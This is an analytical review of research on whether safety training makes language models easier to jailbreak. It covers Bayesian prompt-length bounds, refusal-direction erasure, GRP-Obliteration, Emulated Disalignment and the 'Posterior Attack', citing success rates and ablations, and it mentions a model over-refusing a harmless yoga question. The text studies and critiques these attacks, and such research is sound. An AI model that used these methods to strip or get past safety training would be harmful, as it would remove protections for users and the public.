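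Another experiment treated the chat model as the whole mixture. The researchers gave it longer and longer prompts written by a stand-in and measured how fast its predictions converged on the stand-in's. The initial gap between the predictions approximates log 1/α, and the rate at which it closes approximates β. Dividing the first by the second gave 3 for agreeableness, so the model should turn bad after about three sentences. The researchers then sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and labelled them by hand. The replies turned bad at roughly the predicted length, and a default protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

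The same convergence method gave a β of 1 to 2 for the base version of Llama 2 13B, about a fifth of the chat model's. From this, Wolf and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may lower α while raising β, making the suppressed behaviour easier for an attacker to reach. They call this an "open conjecture" and leave it to future work.

In their own results, the base model was easier to prompt into bad behaviour. After one sentence it was already producing bad replies, while the chat model was still producing only good ones. If training did raise β, the increase was too small to cancel the fall in α.

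The fivefold difference is also uncertain, because the two tests used different text formats. The base model's prompts separated statements with line breaks, while the chat model's used the markers that open and close a user's turn, which mean nothing to a base model. The researchers chose these markers because the chat model resisted prompts with line breaks but misbehaved with the markers. Each format also had its own stand-in, so some of the difference in β may come from formatting.

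The chat model's resistance to the line-break format is also a difficulty for the theory. This resistance allowed the same model to serve as P₊ in the first experiment, where it kept behaving well while reading text from an ill-behaved stand-in. If the chat model contained that stand-in with anything like the estimated weight, the text should have made it behave badly. Either the true weight was far smaller, or the stand-in was a poor copy of whatever bad behaviour the model contains.

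### What the bound leaves open

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient prompt length, but a much shorter prompt may also work. If the bound is shorter after training, the theorem guarantees that a shorter prompt will work than it did before, but the shortest working prompt could have stayed the same or become longer.

The requirement that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt is stronger than it looks. In the simplest case, every sentence is either wholly good or wholly bad, and P₋ writes only bad ones. The probability that the unprompted model writes an unbroken run of bad sentences is then at least α, however long the run. But if a model has a 5% chance of returning permanently to good behaviour after each bad sentence, the probability of 100 further bad sentences in a row is only 0.6%. This probability approaches zero as the run gets longer, so no positive α exists and the theorem does not apply.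 The framework therefore assumes the persistence that Nardo had conjectured. Such a model would still be vulnerable, because its next sentence after a bad prompt would be bad 95% of the time, but the theorem would not be the explanation.

The experiments also differ from ordinary jailbreaking. Both behaviours are attitudes a model expresses, and neither involves helping with a crime. The researchers judged each reply by its first sentence alone, which would miss a model that starts to comply and then stops, or one that first refuses and then complies.

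### Later tests of the two parameters

Later work has found more evidence for training lowering α than for it raising β. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested Anthropic's models in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and found that safety training reduced the starting probability of harmful replies but left the rate at which longer prompts raise it largely unchanged. They also point out that reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few replies. That could raise a measured β for any unfamiliar text, harmful or not.

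The closest test of the trade-off comes from Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They model how a language model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt. After *n* examples, the odds in favour of the behaviour are

prior odds × (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

P⁺ is the probability of an example under the behaviour it illustrates, P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The prior corresponds to α, and the evidence from one example, K × log(P⁺/P⁻), corresponds to β.

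Arora and colleagues fitted this law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits. Tuning lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples both versions became almost certain to show them. The researchers conclude that tuning did not reduce how well the model could learn these behaviours from its prompt. Suppose that each example triples the odds of an unsafe behaviour and that training changes only the prior, cutting it from 10% to 0.1%. The number of examples needed for even odds then rises from 2 to about 6.3. The attack still works, so training in this case leaves an existing route open rather than creating a new one.

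This evidence also has limits. Curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit the data about equally well, so the fitted prior may not correspond to anything inside the model. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the tuning taught helpfulness as well as safety. The tuned model was generally better at learning from examples, though not on the harmful requests, so a rise in β on some other test could come from better learning in general.

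Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, then tuned them towards one of the five. Light tuning on examples mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also lowered the probability the models assigned to each source's own text, including the preferred source's. If the same happened to a harmful behaviour in a real model, each example would become weaker evidence for it, and β would tend to fall.

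*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that alignment training moved the internal representations of safe and harmful prompts further apart in Qwen-7B. It treats this distance as a measure of robustness because earlier work had found that the two are correlated. This need not contradict the idea that greater separation is dangerous, because the distance concerns how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart, while β concerns how strongly bad text in the prompt counts against the well-behaved part. Training could increase both, making some attacks harder and others easier.

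### Other impossibility results

Most other theorems in this area concern gaps that training leaves behind. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that alignment training creates only local "safety regions", because its data cover a small part of what the model read in pretraining. For prompts outside those regions, they derive a lower bound on the risk of harmful output:

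risk ≥ ½ × (risk of the base model − a correction for how far training moved the model)

The bound is at most half the base model's risk, so it is compatible with training that makes a model safer everywhere. The derivation also assumes that the alignment term has no effect outside the training data, whereas safety training is meant to have at least some effect on unfamiliar prompts. In experiments, an attack that relies on such unfamiliar inputs succeeded 100% of the time on 19 of 23 models, including the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. This is strong evidence of a gap in those models, but it does not show that training caused the gap.

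*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet one ideal for harmful inputs and a different ideal for harmless ones. The proof treats the model as a real-analytic function, a very smooth function whose values on any small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. A model that matches the first ideal exactly on the harmful inputs must therefore follow it on the harmless ones too. The result covers only exact matches. Smooth functions can come extremely close to two different targets on separate regions, which would be good enough for a developer.

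Some results concern whether any defence can be complete. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The argument does not show how common the successful prompts are or how hard they are to find. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies training that leaves every output possible, much as Wolf and colleagues assume that α stays above zero. Giving filters more computing power in its experiments reduced harmful output but did not eliminate it. The paper presents the remaining harmful output as a risk in the systems tested and explicitly does not claim that alignment is impossible.

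*Mission Impossible* (2024) makes a separate assumption about how far an attacker can move the model. It splits a prompt into a harmful concept and the query wrapped around it, and assumes that rewording the query can shift the distribution of replies towards harm by up to a fixed distance. Training then protects the model to the extent that it puts harmful replies beyond that distance. If training also increased the distance an attacker could cover, that would correspond to a rising β, but the paper takes the distance as given.

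Such conditions hold for some models and not others. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits on defences that process a prompt before the model receives it, but the theorems apply only if the model has a region of unsafe prompts. The paper draws on maps that arrange prompts by how indirect they are and how much authority they invoke. The failure rate across the map was 93.9% for Llama-3-8B, 64.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for GPT-5-Mini, so the theorems do not imply that defending GPT-5-Mini this way is impossible. A two-dimensional map could easily miss an unsafe prompt, but the result shows that impossibility theorems of this kind need not apply to every model.

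*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that most long answers are out of reach for short prompts, even if an attacker tries them all. Probabilities add up to one, so for any one prompt, at most 100 different answers can each have a probability of 1% or more. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which guarantees a bad kind of next sentence but not any particular text. An attacker who wants insults can accept any of many answers, but one who wants a long and exact set of instructions may need a prompt for one specific answer or one of a handful.

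## Experiments on model internals: reversing what safety training separated

The AI alignment paradox is the thesis that the better developers align a model, the easier they may make it for adversaries to misalign it. It resembles Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that training raises β, but it covers a model's internal states and finished outputs as well as its prompts. West and Aydin (2024) set out the thesis in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM* that contains no new experiment.

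### The argument and its three cases

The argument starts from the claim that developers define good behaviour by contrast with bad. Harmlessness, for example, is the absence of harm, so a model needs some representation of harm to avoid it. Training then isolates this contrast from everything else the model represents, such as topic and style, so an attacker can reverse it without disturbing the rest. The resulting model is just as capable but has the opposite values.

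A model can't refuse harmful requests selectively unless it can tell them apart from harmless ones. The claim that safety training creates this distinction is weaker, since a base model may have learned it already.

West and Aydin describe three ways to exploit the paradox, one of which is to change a model's internal states. As an example, they compare the states just before a neutral reply about Vladimir Putin with those just before a favourable one. If the difference is roughly the same for every question, adding it to the model's states turns neutral replies into favourable ones. They argue that in a better aligned model this difference captures good and bad more accurately.

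They credit Wolf and colleagues with theoretical and empirical evidence that prompt-based jailbreaks work better on models that distinguish good from bad behaviour more sharply. But Wolf and colleagues only conjectured this, and their base model was easier to prompt into bad behaviour than their chat model.

In the last case, the attacker trains a separate "value editor" to rewrite the aligned model's answers, without changing the model itself. A well-aligned model is good at turning slanted text into balanced text, and the attacker can use its corrections as examples to teach the editor the reverse. Better alignment plausibly helps the attacker here. But the editor can only reword what the model has written, so it could slant a news summary but couldn't supply a dangerous recipe that the model had declined to give.

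### The refusal direction

The case about internal states is the easiest to test. As a model reads a prompt, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Suppose there were only two activations, with harmless requests clustered around (1, 3) and harmful ones around (5, 3). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives (4, 0), an arrow pointing right. The vertical coordinate might represent something unrelated, such as the topic.

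The arrow is a refusal direction if moving along it changes whether the model refuses. Shifting a harmless request four units to the right puts it among the harmful ones, and the model refuses it. Setting the horizontal coordinate to zero moves both clusters to (0, 3), and the model answers every request.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the activations that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many points in each network and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction made the models far less likely to refuse 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds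 that yoga could be dangerous.

On a separate set of harmful requests, erasing the direction raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate reached 23% with the developer's default system prompt and 80% without it. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, but scores on a truthfulness test fell.

This attack needs access to the model's weights, but a prompt can affect the same direction. Arditi and colleagues tested only one small Qwen model and one optimised string of characters. They found that appending the string to harmful requests suppressed the direction to about the level seen with harmless requests.

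Whether safety training created the refusal direction matters for the paradox. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues report that the direction already exists in base models and that training repurposes it. Two later studies complicate this. In one of them, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through its published training stages. The base model rarely refused, and erasing the direction estimated from it had almost no effect. After the first round of training on example replies, erasing the direction reduced refusals.

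*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied refusal directions from base models to their trained versions. In Gemma 2 9B, erasing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while erasing the trained model's own direction cut them to zero. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, however, erasing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%.

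These results are compatible if pretraining teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training connects that distinction to refusal and reshapes it somewhat. On that reading, safety training built a refusal mechanism that an attacker can switch off, rather than separating good from bad as the paradox requires.

### One direction or several

Later work suggests that a single direction is often enough to control refusal but does not represent all of it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

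*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a shared core, with additional features that shape the refusal's style. Erasing one direction left other components in place.

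Whether recognising harm and refusing are separate matters more to the paradox than the number of directions. If they are separate, an attacker who erases the refusal direction changes how the model responds to harm, but may leave intact its ability to distinguish good from bad.

### Undoing safety training in open-weight models

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that a method developers use to make models better behaved can also remove their safety training. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has a model produce several replies to a prompt, scores them and makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a technique they call GRP-Obliteration, Microsoft's researchers changed what earned a high score. Training on a single mild prompt, which mentioned no violence or crime, then undid the safety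 training of 15 language models, including versions of GPT-OSS, Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

Training on a single prompt from one harm category made GPT-OSS-20B more compliant in every category of a standard test. The same approach worked on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten prompts from one category. These broad effects suggest that refusals of different kinds of harm share a mechanism, which fits the paradox's idea of one general contrast. But the training method strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it would presumably make a base model more harmful too. Microsoft does not report a comparison with a base model, and says that current alignment methods meaningfully reduce harmful output in many real deployments.

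*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, April 2026) compared three ways of undoing safety training, each applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: reinforcement learning that rewards violations, training on examples of harmful replies, and erasing the refusal direction. A judge model rated replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The original Qwen model scored 1.04 and 1.60 on two sets of requests, while all the altered models scored around 4.5 or higher.

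The altered models were equally harmful but differed in other ways:

| Method | School maths score, Qwen / Llama | Harm score after a prompt to reflect on safety, Qwen / Llama | Effect of restoring the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.3% / 84.6% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% / 81.5% | 1.53 / 2.56 | Partial repair |
| Harmful examples | 9.1% / 0.7% | 4.29 / 4.78 | Almost none |
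| Erasing the direction | 69.4% / 84.2% | Moderate fall / larger fall | Strong repair |

The models altered by reinforcement learning are the most interesting for the paradox because they could still tell good from bad but no longer acted on the distinction. When asked to assess a harmful request, they rated it as a violation that a safe assistant should refuse, almost as firmly as the original models did, but they fulfilled it anyway.

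A model trained to answer every request would behave the same way, so this behavior does not by itself show an inversion of values. The paper uses "base model" to mean the safety-trained original. Kabir and Tiganj did not test the models from before safety training, so their results cannot show whether the altered models were any worse than those.

### Removal and reversal

An attack on safety training can either remove its effects, which returns the model to roughly the behaviour of its base model, or reverse them, which makes the model behave worse than the base model. If attackers can only remove the effects, they end up about where they would have been without the training, so only reversal shows that the training added danger.

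Most attacks on model internals seem to work by removing the effects of safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after further training on insecure code. The safety-trained version gave a harmful reply a low probability, while the base model and the misaligned version gave it similarly high probabilities. The misaligned model seems to have lost its safety training rather than learned something new.

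*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, made a better comparison, using a version of GPT-4o that the company had trained to be helpful but never to refuse. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made this model about as misaligned as safety-trained versions given the same fine-tuning. The paper concludes that safety training did not meaningfully increase or decrease the effect. If the incorrect answers had worked by reversing a contrast created by safety training, the safety-trained models should have become more misaligned.

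### Emulated Disalignment

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main test of reversal. Its attack requires access to both a safety-trained model and its base model, including the probabilities each assigns to every possible next token. The attack compares these probabilities to find which tokens safety training discouraged, then makes the base model more likely to produce them.

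In an idealised account, safety training multiplies the probability of each reply by

e^(s × r)

and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's safety score and s is the strength of the training. If s = 1, a harmful reply with a score of −2 becomes about seven times less likely before rescaling. Removing the training would return this factor to 1. The attack aims for

e^(−a × s × r)

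where a is an amplification that the attacker chooses. With a = 1, the same harmful reply becomes about seven times *more* likely than in the base model. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version would match the result of training the base model to score badly on safety. The practical version works token by token and only approximates this.

The researchers tested four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests from three datasets. Two automated judges rated the replies. One comparison was a base model prompted to misbehave. A better control used the same technique without a safety-trained model, contrasting the base model with itself under two different instructions. The first three columns of figures give the share of all replies rated harmful. The last two, calculated from the paper's results, show how far the full attack exceeded the control,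 in percentage points.

| Base and trained model | Prompted base model | Control without safety-trained model | Full attack | Excess on harmful requests | Excess on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 and Vicuna | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral and Mistral Instruct | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 8.2 | 11.9 |
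| Alpaca and Beaver | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% | 3.2 | 17.0 |

In all four pairs, the full attack produced more harmful output than both the prompted base model and the control, which is evidence of reversal. The Alpaca pair is especially useful because Alpaca had already learned to follow instructions but had no safety guidelines, so the difference between it and Beaver should mostly reflect safety training. In the other pairs, the trained model had also learned to follow instructions, which could account for some of the difference.

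The effect is smaller, though, than Zhou and colleagues' headline claim that the attack doubles the harmfulness of base models. Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose by 15.7 points, but the control accounts for 6.7 of them, and for two thirds of Alpaca's rise.

Most of the excess over the control also came on harmless requests. The researchers explain that the attack tends to make even these replies start with something harmful, and the model then continues that way. A chatbot that answers an innocent question with abuse is misaligned, but this is of little use to an attacker who wants help with a crime. On harmful requests, the excess was only 3 to 8 points, and the judges do not measure whether a harmful reply would be useful.

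There seems to be no independent replication, and the models date from 2023. The closest later work, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), uses the contrast for the opposite purpose. It pushed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further from its base model and found signs that the model's safe behaviour extended to later parts of its replies. So the contrast is still informative about safety in a newer model, but the paper does not test whether reversing it would produce a model worse than the base model.

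### Does stronger safety training make the contrast easier to reverse?

Zhou and colleagues also tested the paradox's central prediction, that the safer a model is, the more harmful it becomes when attacked. They trained seven models from one base model, varying the strength of safety training over a 64-fold range, and applied the attack to each. The prediction held over most of the range but not at the strongest settings. There, the attacked models gave brief replies that limited the harm they could do, and training the base model directly to be harmful worked much better.

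The trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the product a × s matters in the idealised formula. Doubling the strength of the training has the same effect as doubling the amplification, which takes the attacker no extra effort. An attacker with a weakly trained model could therefore reach the same harmful result by amplifying more. This fits the paper's finding that the safest models needed less amplification. In practice, stronger training could still help an attacker, because a weakly trained model may give a contrast too noisy to amplify much. The experiment was not designed to isolate that effect.

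In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether more intensive training makes the internal contrast cleaner. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat further while disturbing its internal activations, so that it had to behave safely despite the disturbance. They expected this to disperse the representation of refusal, but it became more concentrated. Two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54%.

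After the researchers erased each model's own refusal direction, the model with extra safety training still refused 16.9% of 520 requests, compared with 20.4% for the original. The paradox predicts this difference, but the confidence intervals overlap and it could easily be due to chance. Another version, whose extra training disturbed the representation of the input text, refused 38.1%. Extra safety training made refusal harder to erase in that version, so the kind of training seems to matter more than the amount. The experiment tested only the removal of the refusal direction.

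Labunets found that erasing the direction had a larger effect after the later stages of OLMo's training than after the first, although the direction hardly changed between stages. Because the stages differed in their data and methods, this does not show that more training caused the larger effect.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs, using 972 harmful prompts. After refusal directions were used to remove refusal, the newer release refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. With a method that adjusts the weights without estimating a direction, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one increase, in the OLMo pair, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. If safety training has become stronger over time, the paradox implies that newer models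 should be consistently easier to strip, and they were not. However, the releases differ in much besides safety training.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison of versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different safety measures built into pretraining. According to Young, refusals were hardest to remove from the version that combined all the measures.

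### Spreading refusal through the network

If refusal is easy to erase because it is concentrated, developers may be able to spread it out. Labunets traces the concentration to a mundane habit: training examples of refusals often begin with the same words. Each such example pushes the model's activations in a similar direction. The paper measures the spread of the first tokens with a quantity called stable rank, which here has a simple form:

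stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of the 1B model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only the number of openings, and compared the copies at similar refusal rates. More varied openings spread refusal over more directions inside the network, and erasing a single direction then had less effect. On this account, the weakness comes from repetitive training data, which developers can change without reducing the amount of training.

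Training models to explain their refusals at length also makes refusal harder to remove. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models this way, and they still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was removed. Refusal rates in ordinary versions fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. Before any attack, the training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about one point. After the attack, the defended models became less coherent than the ordinary ones, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with their general abilities, the reverse of the isolated contrast in the paradox.

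Other defences try to hide the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins. Refusal scores after abliteration rose by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B, and by 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B, where the defence also made the model less useful. *INSEP* (2026) argues that earlier defences leave harmful and harmless requests easy to separate inside the model, and proposes making them harder to tell apart. *f-GRPO and Beyond* counted such separation as robustness, but an attacker with the weights can also use it to find what to erase.

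Defences that work against one method may fail against another. Young cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which an attacker tried 96 variants of the removal and kept the best. The attack still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models with defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Defences built to disguise a direction may also fail against methods that don't estimate one.

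Spreading refusal offers no obvious protection against Emulated Disalignment, because the attack uses only output probabilities. Withholding the base model might not stop it either. Zhou and colleagues also combined base and safety-trained models from different families that shared a vocabulary, and every combination produced more harmful output than its base model alone.

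## Comparisons across models: does better judgement of harm make a model easier to jailbreak?

An attacker who cannot see inside a model may still be able to exploit its ability to recognise harm. *Safety Paradox* (June 2026) reports that models with better safety judgement are easier to jailbreak in this way. Safety judgement is how accurately a model classifies text as harmful or harmless when asked.

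A model that can recognise a harmful reply must represent, in some form, what such a reply contains. The study's Posterior Attack leads the model to produce text it would itself flag as harmful. The attack takes a single message and, unlike erasing a refusal direction, needs no access to the model's weights.

### The formula

The researchers explain the effect with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a model drafts many replies to a harmful request, and that a share p of the drafts are harmful. This is the ordinary success rate of a plain request. The model then checks its drafts, correctly flagging a share TPR of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging a share FPR of the harmless ones. Among the flagged drafts, the harmful share is

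B = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Dividing the top and bottom by FPR, and writing J for TPR/FPR, gives

B = Jp / (Jp + 1 − p)

J is the rate at which a model flags harmful drafts divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. A model that flags 90% of harmful drafts and 9% of harmless ones has a J of 10. If J is 1, the flags carry no information, so B equals p and the attack gains nothing. As J grows, B approaches 100% for any p above zero.

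From this the paper concludes that steady improvements in safety alignment make the attack more successful. But that follows only if p stays fixed, and lowering p is the main purpose of safety training. Some invented values show how much this matters:

| Hypothetical model | p | J | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals, judgement no better than chance | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Some refusals, fair judgement | 2% | 10 | 17% |
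| Same refusals, better judgement | 2% | 100 | 67% |
| Firmer refusals, better judgement | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |

Raising J from 10 to 100 lifts B from 17% to 67%. If the same training also cuts p to 0.1%, B falls to 9%, below the original 17%. The attack multiplies the odds of a harmful reply, p/(1 − p), by J, so training helps the attacker only if it raises J by a larger factor than it lowers those odds. The formula alone therefore does not determine the net effect. Neither does Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which has much the same structure, with α in place of p and β setting the strength of the evidence.

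All three models that refuse are safer than the one that does not. On these numbers, better judgement can make a safety-trained model less safe than a less discerning one, while leaving it safer than a model with no safety training.

The formula does not fit the measured success rates either. GPT-5 Chat, the version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, fulfilled none of 520 harmful requests when asked plainly, but 98.7% under one version of the attack. If p is zero, the formula makes B zero too. The true rate could be up to about 0.6% and still be compatible with no successes in 520 attempts, but even then J would have to be around 13,000, meaning that the model wrongly flags at most one harmless reply in 13,000. For comparison, the best of eight automated judges that the researchers checked agreed with the human majority 92% of the time.

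The model is probably following an instruction to write a certain kind of text rather than drafting and filtering. It can do this even if it would almost never write such text in response to a plain request. The researchers say the theory motivates their attack but does not uniquely determine it.

### The correlation across 30 models

The researchers measured safety judgement and attack success on 30 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, using 520 harmful requests from a standard set, AdvBench. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The relation was also strong on another set, StrongREJECT, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.81 using the models' ranks, so it does not depend on one collection of requests.

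General ability could produce the same correlation, because a more capable model is better both at classifying text and at following a complicated instruction. A commenter raised this confounder about Nardo's jailbreaks.

Lack of ability can protect a model against other attacks too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, ran 11 jailbreak methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, and found that smaller models sometimes looked safer because they failed to follow multi-step prompts and gave incoherent answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. An attack that hides a request in such a cipher is therefore unlikely to work on Haiku, whatever its safety training.

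How much of the 0.80 could ability explain? Suppose, hypothetically, that general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with both safety judgement and attack success. The correlation that remains after adjusting for ability is

(0.80 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.05

and the paradox disappears. If ability has a correlation of only 0.7 with each, 0.61 remains. Both values seem possible for a set of models that runs from very small ones to 35 billion parameters.

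More capable models aren't always easier to jailbreak, though. Huang and colleagues found that attack success rates generally fell for newer models, most clearly within a single family. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested eight open models with and without jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. MLCommons treats this difference between small and large models as preliminary. The benchmark's judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, and some large models may have failed to decode the disguised prompts.

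So more capable models are not easier to jailbreak in general, and for capability to be the explanation, it would have to matter for this attack in particular. That is plausible, because the attack depends on the model working out what an evaluator would object to. But this explanation is close to the paradox itself, and the two are hard to separate by comparing existing models.

The judge is a further problem. For open models, the researchers used the HarmBench classifier, which had matched human labels on 92% of 404 test cases. Huang and colleagues tried the same classifier on 330 harder cases, with obvious refusals removed, and only 53% of the replies it flagged fully answered the harmful question. If stronger models more often produce text that looks harmful, and the classifier cannot distinguish useful text from useless text, part of the correlation could come from the scoring. The size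 of this effect would depend on how many of the replies were clear-cut.

### Newer models against older attacks

In the paper's tests of commercial models, Posterior Attack succeeded more often on newer versions. Its success rate rose from 78.7% on GPT-4o to 99.0% on GPT-5 Chat, and from 78.3% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most older attacks became less effective on the newer models. The success rate of CodeChameleon, which relies on the model accepting requests disguised as coding tasks, fell by 36.7 percentage points between the two OpenAI models and from 94.0% to 30.4% between the two Claude models. The success rate of FlipAttack, which relies on the model reconstructing scrambled text, fell from 60.8% to zero between the two Claude models.

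The researchers take this as evidence that progress in safety makes models less vulnerable to conventional attacks but more vulnerable to this one. But the older attacks were public, so developers could train against them, and developers had not yet seen the new one. Any new attack that researchers refined on recent models would probably show a similar pattern, even if it had nothing to do with safety judgement.

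Recent models do have narrow weaknesses of other kinds. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models, using the same judge throughout. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average. Half of them never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time against the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A table that included only the 82% attack would greatly overstate how easy the newer model is to jailbreak overall.

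The comparison also depends on which attacks are available. CodeChameleon already succeeded 94.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so an attacker who used the better of the two attacks on each model would have succeeded about as often on the newer one (93.7%). However, the newer model was much safer against an attacker who knew only the older methods.

The OpenAI comparison gives less support to the case for safety training. On StrongREJECT, the better of the same two attacks succeeded 80.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 97.8% on GPT-5 Chat. The rate fell to 21.4% on the full reasoning version of GPT-5, where CodeChameleon was the better attack and Posterior Attack succeeded 15.0% of the time.

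Nobody appears to have replicated these results or published a criticism of them, so the only repetition is the researchers' own on StrongREJECT. It is also unclear how later models would do against Posterior Attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three later Claude models with four other kinds of attack, the most effective of which succeeded in about 5% to 9% of attempts.

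### Which ingredients do the work?

Posterior Attack combines its central request with two other ingredients: a permissive system prompt that encourages the model to comply, and a framing that puts the model in the position of a safety evaluator. The system prompt has no special connection with safety judgement. The researchers removed the ingredients in turn on six models, with these success rates:

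| Model | Plain request with permissive system prompt | Attack without that system prompt | Attack without evaluator framing | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 31.7% | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 39.0% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8% | 97.5% | 57.7% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | 93.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

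On Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the attack's success came from the permissive system prompt, which alone led the model to fulfill 82.5% of harmful requests. Without that prompt, the attack succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for plain requests, so the attack also has an effect of its own. But the rise between the two Claude generations may mostly reflect a change in how the models respond to system prompts. The researchers could not check this because access to Sonnet 3.7 had ended in May 2026.

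FlipAttack never succeeded on Sonnet 4.6, which makes the Claude result stranger, because plain requests with the same permissive system prompt usually succeeded. Apparently the scrambled text either triggered refusals that the plain requests did not, or made the answers worse.

The OpenAI comparison also depends heavily on wording. Removing the permissive system prompt cuts the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat from 20.3 points to 5.0, while removing the evaluator framing increases it to 98.2. Every version shows a rise, which counts in favour of the paradox, but the size varies too much to measure anything very stable about the models.

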